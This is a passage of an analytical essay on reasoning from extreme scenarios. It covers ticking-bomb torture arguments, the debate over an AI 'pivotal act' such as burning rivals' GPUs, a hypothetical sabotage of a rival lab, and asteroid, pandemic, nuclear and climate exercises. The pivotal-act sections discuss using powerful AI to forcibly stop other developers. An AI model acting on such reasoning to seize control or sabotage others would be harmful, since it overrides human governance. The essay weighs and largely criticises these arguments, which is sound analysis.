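Here p is the chance that the emergency is real, s is the chance that the act would then prevent the disaster, a is the chance that the best milder option would prevent it, and c is the act's own harm as a share of the disaster's. The story's author makes the answer obvious by setting p and s to 1 and a to 0, and by weighing one man's pain against a city, which makes c tiny.

Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the bomb exists and this man can find it, a 40% chance that torture would get the truth out of him in time, and a 30% chance that ordinary questioning and a search would have worked anyway. The left side falls from 1 to 0.05. (People who think torture is wrong whatever its results will reject the whole calculation.)

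The philosopher Henry Shue accepted in 1978 that torture could be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking-bomb story, but he warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". He had hardened his view by *Torture in Dreamland* (Shue, 2006), where he objected that the story adds convenient features, such as the right prisoner and a prompt, truthful answer, and leaves out inconvenient ones, mainly the organisation that torture requires. Somebody has to train the torturers, pay them and keep them in practice, and a state that does this will find other uses for them.

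Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, similarly objects that the scenario assumes certainty, while real officials have to weigh the definite suffering of someone who may be innocent against a mere chance of saving lives. Luban later examined three supposed real-life ticking bombs and found them disputed at best and urban legends at worst. *Heaven*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, goes through what an interrogator would have to be sure of and concludes that nobody could be. It gives most weight to whether a state could confine torture to such rare cases. It also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks a legal system corrupts itself by permitting torture.

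The critics' point about practice matters more for policy. A law allowing torture would have to apply whenever the police believe a prisoner could help save lives, even if they are wrong. If they are right about one prisoner in 20, they will torture 19 people who could not have saved anybody for each one who could.

### What the story does prove

Defenders of the thought experiment can accept all of this. A single imaginable exception, however unlikely, would refute the claim that torture is wrong in every possible case. As with the 26-week crisis and the emergency plan, the case never has to happen. Some defenders think torture could be permissible against a man guilty of a deadly threat that nothing else can avert, but still oppose "torture warrants", the court orders that the lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed.

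The reply is logically sound. An absolutist must either find something wrong with the imagined case or insist that torture would be wrong even there, which some do. But the reply doesn't refute an absolute legal ban. A hospital can forbid its surgeons to operate drunk, with no exceptions, even though anyone can imagine a patient whom only a drunk surgeon could save. The hospital only needs to believe that its surgeons would do more harm if the rule had an exception. Shue took a similar position in 1978. He wanted torture to stay illegal, so that anyone who used it would have to defend it in court.

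Listeners don't reliably keep the moral claim and the legal one apart. In *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and politics, describes the hypothetical as a wedge. Once people admit that torture would be proper at some point, the debate moves on to how serious the consequences have to be, and in a war on terrorism they can always be enormous. Lauren Gelman (2006), in a post with the same title as Luban's essay, recalls the same move in the argument over government access to encryption keys. Officials kept asking about a kidnapped little girl they couldn't save because they couldn't decrypt something, but the policy would have covered a great many people who weren't kidnappers.

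### One drastic act

Some people who expect very powerful AI to kill everyone have reached a conclusion with a similar structure. They think the first developer to build such an AI safely will have to use it to stop all the others, by force if necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a step large enough to do this a "pivotal act". In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he argues for it by ruling out the other options one at a time.

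He argues that companies can't simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He estimates that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. The leader can't settle for a weak, safe system either, since somebody else will build a strong one, so the leader has to do something that prevents the others from going ahead. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't do this, because if today's means were enough, people wouldn't need to wait for AI.

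Yudkowsky's usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says that he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. Reading the essay as permission for such an act misses his main conclusion, which is that making a system this powerful safe is extremely hard, that developers will get only one real attempt, and that they aren't on course to succeed.

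The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had already attacked the idea that April. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, says that he had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom weren't joking. He sets it out in three lines:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it with human values very carefully.
2. If the first group builds it safely but other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe version.
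3. Therefore the first group should use its AI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch agrees with the first two lines, apart from a quibble about who would be letting the other projects continue. He denies that the third follows from them, because it also needs the premise that nobody else can stop those projects. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will probably develop abilities that astonish people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

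He also thinks the plan does harm years before anyone acts on it. A company that means to attack its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they will find it hard to work with outsiders. A new employee with doubts will look like a traitor. Competitors who hear of the plan, perhaps from a former employee, will fear for their own safety and hurry to build a powerful system first. If the company does end up with such a system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. All of this harm belongs in c, and it occurs even if the emergency never comes. A scenario that opens on the day of the decision omits it, much as the ticking-bomb scenario omits the torturer's training.

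### Compared with what?

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replied under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that Critch had made only half of the comparison. Plans to act alone may have all these problems and still be more likely to work than plans that depend on the world's governments. He doubted that frightening demonstrations would move governments, because they had seen what "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, could do and had plenty of proposals for regulating it, but still hadn't banned it. That research should be easier to regulate than AI, because everybody knows what a plague is and no huge industry depends on the research. Wentworth thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude".

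Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth saw the point but kept to his comparison.

He is right about what has to be compared, because the inequality contains s − a, and a list of drawbacks to acting alone doesn't give a value for a. But his orders of magnitude were a personal judgement, and they depend heavily on what counts as success. Another commenter asked what the victorious team would do the next morning. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories and race harder than before. To prevent this, the team would have to be able to defeat their armies and then more or less govern the world. A reply conceded that destroying the chips wouldn't be enough without a way to stop people making new ones. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, written after the release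 of GPT-5, raises the same concern, that the idea focuses too much on hardware and too little on people and power.

A drastic act seems likely to work mainly when the story ends on the day it succeeds. The ticking-bomb scenario also assumes that nothing bad happens later. If the team needs an AI that can run the world safely, building it may be no easier than persuading governments.

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published that June, proposed an alternative in which many companies and states could each carry out part of the change, such as a shared system for shutting down machines that run rogue AI. Yudkowsky commented that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused? It's fair to ask for such details, since naming an option doesn't show that it is available, and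 Yudkowsky asked the same of readers trying to save Harry Potter.

Critch's most useful point is the distinction between an act and the person who would do it. He thinks that humanity should have ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI developers are the wrong people to prepare them. This is close to the reply about torture, that an imaginable emergency might justify an act without justifying any particular group in preparing for it. The same distinction came up in the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a later article in which Yudkowsky called for international limits on AI that governments would enforce, by military strikes if necessary. One commenter who supported treaties "with teeth" warned that this didn't make it acceptable to propose ideas that merely sound as extreme.

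### A comfortable improbability

Yudkowsky had himself given a good warning against desperate plans in "Death with Dignity", a post from April 2022, when he thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve the alignment problem. He imagined a reader with a clever scheme who says that everyone should act as if it will work, because they are all dead if it doesn't, so only the futures where it succeeds matter.

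Yudkowsky answers that someone who assumes a falsehood because it is convenient has stopped planning for the real world. People also don't stop at one such assumption. When they meet the next unpleasant fact, they decide they are doomed if it's true, so they assume it isn't. The chance that all the assumptions hold shrinks quickly, as it does with the steps of a long scenario. Yudkowsky thinks the argument could justify at most one improbable assumption ever, and that the people who use it don't keep count of their assumptions. He adds that schemes based on such assumptions usually do harm in practice, and they use up people and money that could have been ready for an unexpected piece of luck.

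Yudkowsky compares this with robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people count the grateful poor as a consequence but forget the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, and what happens to a society where people rob banks for good causes. He advises them to stop calculating and ask themselves in the ordinary way whether the act is wrong.

One reader objected that if extinction is the alternative, people should break ordinary moral rules for even an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of survival. The reply was that people usually misjudge such tiny improvements, and tend to get even the direction wrong. That seems decisive, because someone who can't tell a tiny gain from a tiny loss has no reason to do certain harm in pursuit of the gain.

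*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects to this pessimism. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing game. Looking for outs is good advice, provided that people remember how unlikely each one is and don't plan as though they already had it.

The assumption that nothing else can work may also be a comfortable one. It sounds grim, but it excuses the person who makes it from negotiating, drafting laws or persuading people who dislike her. Someone already drawn to a drastic act has the same reason to assume that the alternatives are certain to fail as someone with a clever scheme has to assume that it is certain to succeed.

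### Deciding in a hurry

The people in these stories also have very little time, and that changes how people choose. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson tested this in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988). They asked people to choose between gambles on a computer that tracked which chances and payoffs they looked at, and in what order. With 25 seconds for each choice, people mostly worked faster and became slightly more selective. With 15 seconds, they ignored more of the information and also changed their method, tending to compare the gambles one feature at a time instead of assessing each gamble as a whole.

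This was mostly sensible, because in the researchers' simulations several crude rules did better under a time limit than careful weighing that ran out of time. But all the gambles were on the screen from the start. In an emergency, someone has to think of the options first, and she may never reconsider one that she rules out early. The lead-time test is also a crude rule, and a planner in a hurry could easily use it to rule out the 60-week agreement for good.

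In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy's advisers argued in secret for most of a week about how to respond. Many of them favoured air strikes at first, but the president chose a naval blockade, which left the Soviet leaders time to back down. The president's brother Robert, who was attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

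That is one participant's opinion about something that didn't happen, and in recordings of the early meetings he is more willing to use force than he appears in the memoir. If anything, this supports his point, because he seems to have been one of the people who changed their minds. The advisers also didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invading army on the beaches.

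The blockade was partly a way to get more time. Anyone facing a short deadline should look for an action that does the same before choosing between actions that can't be undone.

### Four questions about a closed option

Suppose that in week 20 a manager at the specimen's developer proposes sabotaging the rival's computers. She says that no new law can pass in time and the rival won't stop, so sabotage is the only option left. Her colleagues could ask her four questions about each option she has ruled out.

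People working through a scenario that leaves few options should first ask who closed each one. The scenario's author ruled out new laws, but for the characters this is only a prediction about legislators. The head of the rival ruled out stopping, and he can change his mind. If the head of the developer has refused to wait, he could reverse that decision immediately. It also matters that the manager's own company would gain from the sabotage.

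Contested bills move slowly, which is decent evidence that a new law would come too late, but not evidence against using existing powers. The claim about the rival may rest on very little evidence. In the repaired version of the story, each company head thinks the other is careless, so the rival's staff could be making the same case for sabotage with the names swapped.

The manager should also be able to say what would reopen the option. Perhaps the rival would stop if it saw the worrying test results, or if both companies let in an inspector they trusted. A partial pause like those of August 2026 might give them a few weeks to find out. If she can't name anything that would change her mind, she is treating a guess as a certainty. Options can reopen within a couple of years. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expected every known pivotal act to stay outside what politicians would discuss. By 2024 MIRI,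 the research institute he co-founded, was planning to put policy and public communication ahead of research, partly to bring its main concerns into that discussion. The institute evidently no longer thought it pointless to try, though this doesn't show that the policies will pass. Akash's complaint about leaving governments out of a plan applies here too.

Finally, she may have misjudged the emergency, and ruling out the telephone call lowers the confidence she needs before sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose the sabotage has a 60% chance of preventing the disaster and does a fifth as much harm as the disaster would. If there really is no alternative, sabotage is worthwhile once the emergency is more than about 33% likely to be real. If a telephone call and a joint pause would have a 30% chance of working, the threshold rises to about 67%. In the specimen, competent people disagree about what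 the test results mean, so she may not be 67% confident.

The two mistakes also do very different amounts of harm. If the worrying results turn out to come from a faulty test, a pause will have delayed the developer by a few weeks. Sabotage would have harmed a rival when the world was in no danger, and given that rival strong reasons to retaliate and to work in secret.

John Q (2004), in *The ticking bomb problem*, asks what someone who has tortured a prisoner should do next, whether or not the belief that led to the torture was correct. The manager should have an answer to this before she starts. She could plan to tell the authorities at once, hand over the test results and let a court judge her, as Shue wanted for torturers. If her plan depends on secrecy, nobody will be able to tell her that she was wrong.

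## What have scenario exercises done for other catastrophic risks?

Asteroid researchers publish their emergency planning exercises, including the orbits and launch dates in the fictional scenarios and reports on what went badly. In 2025 they had a real threat to compare the exercises with. People who work on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change have also used extreme scenarios, though it is harder to tell what effect those had.

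A change that follows an exercise may have begun before the exercise or resulted from some other event.

### Twenty-six weeks to impact

Every two years, specialists at the international Planetary Defense Conference work through an invented asteroid threat. In the 2021 scenario, astronomers discovered an asteroid on 19 April that might hit Earth on 20 October, 26 weeks later. By coincidence, the specimen has the same time limit. The chance of impact was about 5% at first, and the asteroid could have been anywhere from 35 to 700 metres across.

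The usual way to prevent an asteroid impact is to change the asteroid's speed slightly, years ahead, so that it misses Earth. Barbee, Benson and colleagues (2021), in *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*, worked out what this would take at short notice. A spacecraft couldn't reach the asteroid until about three months before impact. By then the asteroid's speed would have to change by 65.9 centimetres per second, compared with 25.5 at six months. For a fairly light asteroid 130 metres across, that would mean ramming it with about 294 tonnes of spacecraft, launched on some 37 very large rockets two weeks after the discovery. An impact that hard would almost certainly break the asteroid up and could leave large pieces heading for Earth.

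The remaining option was to blow the asteroid apart with a nuclear device. Nobody could really have launched a spacecraft in time, but Barbee and colleagues assumed for discussion that one could leave within two to six weeks of the order. The mission would destroy the asteroid in about 64% of cases, cutting the chance of impact from 5% to 1.8%. But the average number of people affected would fall by only a fifth, from about 5,900 to 4,700, because the mission would fail in the cases where the asteroid was largest and would do the most damage. An official who heard only about the lower chance of impact would greatly overestimate the mission's benefit.

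The exercise ended with a strike on central Europe. The European Space Agency's *Lessons learnt from simulated strike* (2021) reports that the space agencies' joint planning group concluded, at the end of June in the story, that no mission could leave in time. Barbee and colleagues had already presented that conclusion on the second day. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defense officer, told Vice in *Scientists Tried and Failed to Stop a Hypothetical Deadly Asteroid* (2021) that one aim was to make emergency managers think about an impact that nobody could prevent. With so little time, they couldn't leave the problem to the rocket engineers. This is a good reason for an author to rule out an option, as long as nobody later cites the result as proof that asteroids can't be stopped.

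The more useful finding was Chodas and Wheeler's (2021) judgment, in *Asteroid 2021 PDC Detected by Radar*, that a more sensitive telescope survey in 2014 would almost certainly have spotted the asteroid on an earlier pass. That would have given seven years' warning, enough for a simple ramming mission. The survey would have provided more time without making the rocket any faster, unlike the preparation in the lead-time test, which sped up an action.

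### What became of eleven gaps

In February 2022 the United States ran its own short-warning exercise, described in NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022). More than 200 people took part, many of them police officers, firefighters and other emergency staff in North Carolina. The asteroid was again six months away. When the players first met, 12 days after its discovery, the chance of impact was 71%. At the second meeting, two months before impact, it was 100%, and the asteroid was going to hit North Carolina. The players did not learn that it was about 70 metres across until six days before impact.

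It was again too late for a space mission. According to Scientific American's *NASA Asteroid Threat Practice Drill Shows We're Not Ready*, diverting the asteroid would have taken at least 12 spacecraft like DART, which NASA deliberately crashed into an asteroid in September 2022. DART had taken more than five years from concept to collision. The players discussed hitting the asteroid with a nuclear missile at the last minute, but nobody knew whether this would work.

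The organisers listed 11 gaps in American preparations. Two years later, NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) reported what had happened to each one. None of RAND's published reports on its AI games includes a follow-up like this. The table lists seven of the gaps, with a judgement, not NASA's, about whether the exercise deserves credit.

| Gap found in 2022 | Progress by April 2024 | Credit to the exercise |
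|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroids earlier | A new space telescope on track to launch in late 2027 | Little, since NASA was already developing it in 2021 |
| Radar images of small, fast asteroids | Still a gap, with upgrades under study | Unclear |
| Quick launch of a scouting mission | Three workshops and a report | Probably some, but no spacecraft |
| Too few people able to model the damage | More staff trained | Probably a good deal |
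| Maps and charts hard to use without an expert | New designs, partly based on the 2022 lessons | A good deal |
| Nuclear missile as a last resort | A finished study | Probably a good deal, since the 2022 report asked for one |
| Plans to deal with false information | No further work on a strategy | None |

NASA claimed in a summary of the 2024 exercise that the 2022 report "led to investments and actions" on some of the gaps. That is believable for the cheap items, which the organisers could mostly deal with themselves. The most expensive item was under way before anyone sat down to play. On the law about nuclear explosions in space, NASA counts as progress a report by an international legal group, but the only report by that group in its list of documents dates from April 2020. (It also credits Hollywood films with helping to make the public more aware of asteroids.)

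The exercise may yet deserve more credit, because two years is a short time to build a radar. It could, for example, have strengthened the case for the telescope in budget meetings. To show this, somebody would have to ask the officials who protected the telescope's funding what persuaded them.

### Fourteen years is a deadline too

The 2024 exercise gave about 95 participants much more time. In its scenario, an asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038, more than 14 years away. The asteroid was most likely between 100 and 320 metres across, and telescopes couldn't see it again for seven months. An impact could affect anywhere from nobody to 20 million people.

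With more time, the players could consider missions that earlier players couldn't. A spacecraft could fly past the asteroid to examine it, for $200–400 million. Another could travel alongside it for months and measure its mass, for $800 million to $1 billion. Several later missions could push the asteroid off course. Senior leaders heard proposals to start on the scouting missions at once, and one to wait for telescope observations in November 2024.

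Even with the impact 14 years off, waiting seven months for new observations would probably have delayed the fly-past spacecraft's arrival by a year, from July 2027 to July 2028. The first proposed launch was in November 2025, and such a spacecraft normally takes three years to build. A government that waited would have had 12 months to build it and would almost certainly have missed that date. The next proposed launch was in September 2027, 34 months after the new observations. That is just short of the usual three years, so any further delay would have put the second launch at risk as well.

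Participants wanted more information about the danger but doubted that anyone would pay for the scouting missions needed to get it until the danger was more certain. They also found that nobody had settled how governments would choose between missions or the deadline for each choice. NASA concluded that it would be hard to sustain the effort through 14 years of budgets, elections, staff changes and declining interest in the warning. A planner who had rehearsed only the six-month case from 2022 would have met few of these problems.

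Of the participants who filled in the final form, 91% said they left feeling better prepared, which doesn't show whether they were. SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) reports that Johnson said the largest gap was that astronomers still didn't know the whole population of asteroids. That problem was older than the two-day exercise, which wasn't needed to identify it.

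### The asteroid that missed

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered a real asteroid, 2024 YR4, which soon appeared to have a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), through which observatories share their results, put the chance at 1.3% and issued its first official warning of a possible impact. The UN's space office passed the warning on to all 193 member states the next day. Nine months earlier, players in NASA's exercise had opened envelopes containing a mock version of such a notice.

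The space agencies' planning group, SMPAG, was unusually ready. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that its members had been meeting every week since August to work on the imaginary asteroid for that year's conference. They had also agreed beforehand to take up any object larger than 50 metres with a chance of impact above 1%. RAND's European players had wanted thresholds like these. SMPAG looked at the facts, decided it was too early to act, and kept watching.

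That was the right decision. The chance of impact peaked at about 3% on 18 February, and new observations had ruled out an impact by the 23rd, according to *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*. Such a rise and sudden fall is normal. Suppose the first observations show that the asteroid could be anywhere in a strip of space 100 Earths long on the day of the possible impact, and Earth is inside that strip. The chance of impact is then roughly 1%. Better observations shorten the strip to 33 Earths, and if Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. The next improvement usually leaves Earth outside, and the chance drops to zero. If 1.3% was accurate, about 76 of every 77 such warnings will end without an impact.

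In both six-month exercises, the impact went from possible to certain, because emergency managers would have had little to do if the asteroid had missed. That is reasonable for training, but it gives people no practice at calling off an alarm, which they will nearly always have to do.

Telescope observations ended the alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4, and the rehearsals helped people use the telescopes well. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how the asteroid faded until only the largest telescopes could see it. Time on these is scarce, so IAWN helped observers avoid duplicating each other's work while keeping enough overlap to check the results. Micheli and colleagues also recall the asteroid Apophis, which reached a similar impact probability in 2004, when the field was much less organised. That alarm ended within days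 because somebody found older images in an archive, so good preparation doesn't always determine how quickly an alarm ends.

When asked at a meeting in October 2025 how the real case had differed from the exercises, the chair of SMPAG said that it "never got that far", according to the notes of IAWN (2025). The hard choices about money and rockets remain untested. The chair also said that starting on a mission in 2026 would have been extremely challenging but not necessarily too late. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* (2025), the planetary scientist Patrick Michel similarly called a successful mission "not infeasible" but said that it would have allowed no mistakes.

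Ordinary events also complicated the real case. The asteroid was discovered over Christmas, and wildfires in California and a presidential inauguration followed within weeks. Some organisations weren't sure whether to publish the map of places at risk. NASA's head of science, Nicky Fox, said that the official notice had "wrung out some of the kinks" in the process, The Space Review reported. After the threat to Earth had passed, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose to about 4%, and debris from such an impact might have threatened satellites. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope then ruled out a lunar impact too (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*).

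All this worked partly because everyone accepted the same calculations. Three separate centres computed the asteroid's orbit, and they waited until they agreed before announcing that the chance of impact had passed 1%. It also helped that an asteroid can't react to plans to stop it. People who rehearse an AI crisis have no such agreed calculations, and the threat they are preparing for could speed up in response to their plans.

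### Dark Winter and the number ten

In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn spent two days playing the US president in Dark Winter, an exercise held at an air force base near Washington. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in shopping malls in three states and infected about 3,000 people, and the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine. The players met three times as the National Security Council, covering about two weeks of the story.

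*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), by the exercise's organisers O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, describes how the players soon ran short of vaccine, argued with state governors about who could close borders and enforce quarantine, and struggled to find out how far the disease had spread. By the end, the players had heard a projection of three million cases and a million deaths if the epidemic continued unchecked.

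That projection depends on the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. Starting with 3,000 cases, three further rounds of infection give

3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3,000,000.

If each person infects three others, the same calculation gives 81,000 cases. Meltzer and colleagues (2001) modelled a smallpox attack for the US public health agency and found that, in most past outbreaks, each person infected fewer than two others on average. Gani and Leach (2001) calculated 3.5 to 6 for a modern population with little immunity, which would give about 130,000 to 650,000 cases. Dark Winter's designers defended their figure by citing outbreaks that travellers had brought to Europe, some of which had spread about that fast in winter.

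An exercise can reasonably use a bad case, and some real outbreaks were bad. But only one of the players' two main problems depends heavily on the infection rate of ten. With 81,000 cases, 12 million doses might well be enough to vaccinate everyone who had been near a patient, so the desperate rationing could become unnecessary. The argument with the governors would remain, because it was about legal powers, which are the same at any infection rate. A second two-day game with a rate of three would have shown this.

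Soon afterwards the United States ordered enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, the change people most often connect with Dark Winter. The exercise may have helped, as Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly heard about it that September. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn both came before the larger order. After a real biological attack, officials had little need of an exercise to make them fear another, though Dark Winter could still have affected which disease they thought of next.

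### Monkeypox in May

Nunn also co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on biological as well as nuclear dangers. In March 2021, it and the Munich Security Conference held an exercise for senior health and security experts. In the scenario, terrorists release an engineered monkeypox virus in the fictional country of Brinia in May 2022. Within 18 months, there are more than three billion cases and about 270 million deaths.

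The participants wanted clearer international alerts, national plans that start early without waiting for certainty, and better controls on the misuse of biology. The story encouraged the request for early national plans, since the organisers had written it so that countries that acted early fared much better.

In May 2022 a real outbreak of monkeypox spread through Europe and North America. People on social media found the exercise, saw the date in its story, and claimed that the organisers had known about the outbreak or planned it. The Initiative had set the story about a year ahead, as designers often do, and it pointed out that experts had worried about monkeypox for years. The real virus was a natural strain that killed very few of the people it infected.

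Coincidences like this are bound to happen occasionally. If organisations around the world run 40 outbreak exercises, and each has a 2% chance of naming roughly the right disease and month, the chance that at least one will match is about 55%, so the match is poor evidence of a plot. Anyone who publishes a dated scenario about AI should expect similar accusations.

One later change that fits the recommendations came in 2024, when the Initiative helped to launch an international organisation that works on safeguards against the misuse of biological research. The Initiative had been working towards such a body before the exercise, so the exercise at most gave it another occasion to make the case.

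### The unthinkable

Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, became notorious for describing nuclear wars in detail. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name him among the pioneers of scenario analysis. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he compared wars that would kill between two million and 160 million Americans, and estimated how long the economy would take to recover from each. He thought these outcomes differed enough that governments should prepare for the less terrible ones.

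Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) appalled many readers. The mathematician James Newman, reviewing it in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn answered in *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962) that refusing to discuss a horror doesn't prevent it. His example was forced prostitution in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted as long as it did partly because respectable people wouldn't talk about it.

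This is a sound defence of studying nuclear war, but it doesn't answer the more practical criticisms. Critics argued that a leader who believes the country can recover may take greater risks, and that the enemy may see shelters and recovery plans as preparation for striking first. They also had good reason to doubt the figures, since nobody had ever rebuilt an economy after such a war. In 1983 scientists published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Kahn's recovery times left out this "nuclear winter" because he didn't know about it. Researchers still argue about how severe it would be.

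In June of the same year, American officials played Proud Prophet, a secret war game that lasted about two weeks. Unusually, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and the country's top general took part in the decisions, and the players used real American plans. According to *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, who was involved in the game, the American side used a few nuclear weapons to persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet side took this as an attack and hit back much harder, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges alone.

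Bracken thinks the shock led officials to abandon loose talk about limited nuclear war and several of the ideas behind it. If so, this was one of the most valuable exercises ever run. Its players had the power to change the plans, unlike those in a game played mainly by analysts.

But the evidence is thin. Bracken was writing almost 30 years later about a game whose records are still largely secret, and the part the government has released is heavily censored. There were also other reasons for caution in 1983, such as *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that October had left him "greatly depressed". And American plans continued to include limited nuclear strikes after the game. Stronger evidence would be a document in which an official changes a plan and gives the game as the reason.

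### When the exercise gets out

An exercise can also cause the danger it is meant to prepare for. On 9 November 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, accidentally sent a recording of a simulated missile attack beyond its headquarters as if it were real, and fighter aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, according to an American diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its level of alert.

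The recording was convincing because NORAD had made it for training, which required realism. NORAD later moved its testing to a site separate from the live warning system. This is the clearest case of cause and effect in any of these fields, although the accident prompted the change rather than anything the players learned.

A foreign government watching an exercise can make a similar mistake, and secrecy makes this more likely. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer, and Soviet forces made unusual preparations. According to Eurasia Review, American intelligence reviewers later concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, though the reviewers were unsure how far this fear went.

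### The hottest pathway

Climate researchers seldom run games, but they depend on scenarios. RCP8.5 is a pathway in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100, which would probably warm the world by more than 4°C. It was meant as a high-end case, but many later studies called it "business as usual", and newspapers reported their results as what would happen if nobody did anything.

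In a 2020 *Nature* article, *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters criticized the habit of treating RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as the expected outcome. The scenario assumes that coal use will grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies were leading to roughly 3°C of warming. They worried that readers who took RCP8.5 as the expected outcome would either despair or stop believing climate research.

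Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied the same year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway. They considered it a good guide until about 2050. Both sides can be right about emissions, because the pathways differ little in their early years and most of the improbable coal use comes later. A town choosing a drain to last 20 years can use RCP8.5 without much harm, but a town planning for 2100 has to judge how likely that coal use is.

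In 2021 the UN's climate panel described the likelihood of such high emissions as low because of recent changes in the energy sector. Those changes included cheaper solar and wind power.

A year later, Kemp and colleagues made the opposite complaint in *Climate Endgame* (2022), arguing that researchers had neglected warming above 3°C and knew little about how climate change might lead to mass deaths or the collapse of societies. They wanted research into how one failure could set off others, such as a bad harvest that leads to a war. They thought these unlikely outcomes were worth studying because the damage would be enormous and because a given amount of emissions may cause more warming than scientists expect, so temperatures could get that high with lower emissions than RCP8.5 assumes.

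Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that extreme emissions scenarios were already over-represented in climate research, and that people could overstate catastrophic risks as well as understate them. But most studies using RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway, calculated things like rainfall and crop yields, so a literature with many such studies can still contain very little about famine or war.

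A scenario's label matters most when someone uses the scenario to estimate financial losses. Suppose a port would lose $10 billion in the worst case for sea level rise and $1 billion in a moderate case. An engineer can use the worst case to find which part of the sea wall would fail first. If she calls it business as usual, the port will budget for a $10 billion loss. If she gives it a 5% chance and the moderate case 95%, the expected loss is $1.45 billion, about a third of which still comes from the unlikely worst case.

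## How much should plans rest on the shortest timelines?

The engineer at the port could weigh her two cases because she had a probability and a loss for each. People planning for AI can make the same calculation for different timelines, but they have to guess most of the figures, and a small change in a guess can change the plan.

### Probability and leverage

The value of a plan is

V(plan) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(t) × V(plan if t is true).

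For each timeline t, the planner multiplies the chance that it is the true one by the good the plan would do in that case, then adds up the results. (If the plan would itself delay AI, as a treaty might, she should use the chances that would hold once the plan was under way.)

The second factor is leverage, the expected effect of work if a particular timeline is the true one. Leverage is separate from probability, so believing that AI will probably arrive in 2027 doesn't settle whether work aimed at 2027 does the most good. Someone who puts only 10% on 2027 could reasonably spend all her time on it if her work would matter 20 times as much in that case, while someone who puts 60% on it might have no skills that would be useful within a year.

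Suppose a donor can pay for one of three plans. The emergency plan immediately increases monitoring and security at AI companies. The slow plan trains researchers and prepares a treaty. The flexible plan develops inspection methods that companies could use within months and treaty inspectors could use years later. The values are invented.

| Plan | Value if time is short | Value if time is long |
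|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 1 |
| Slow | 1 | 6 |
| Flexible | 6 | 5 |

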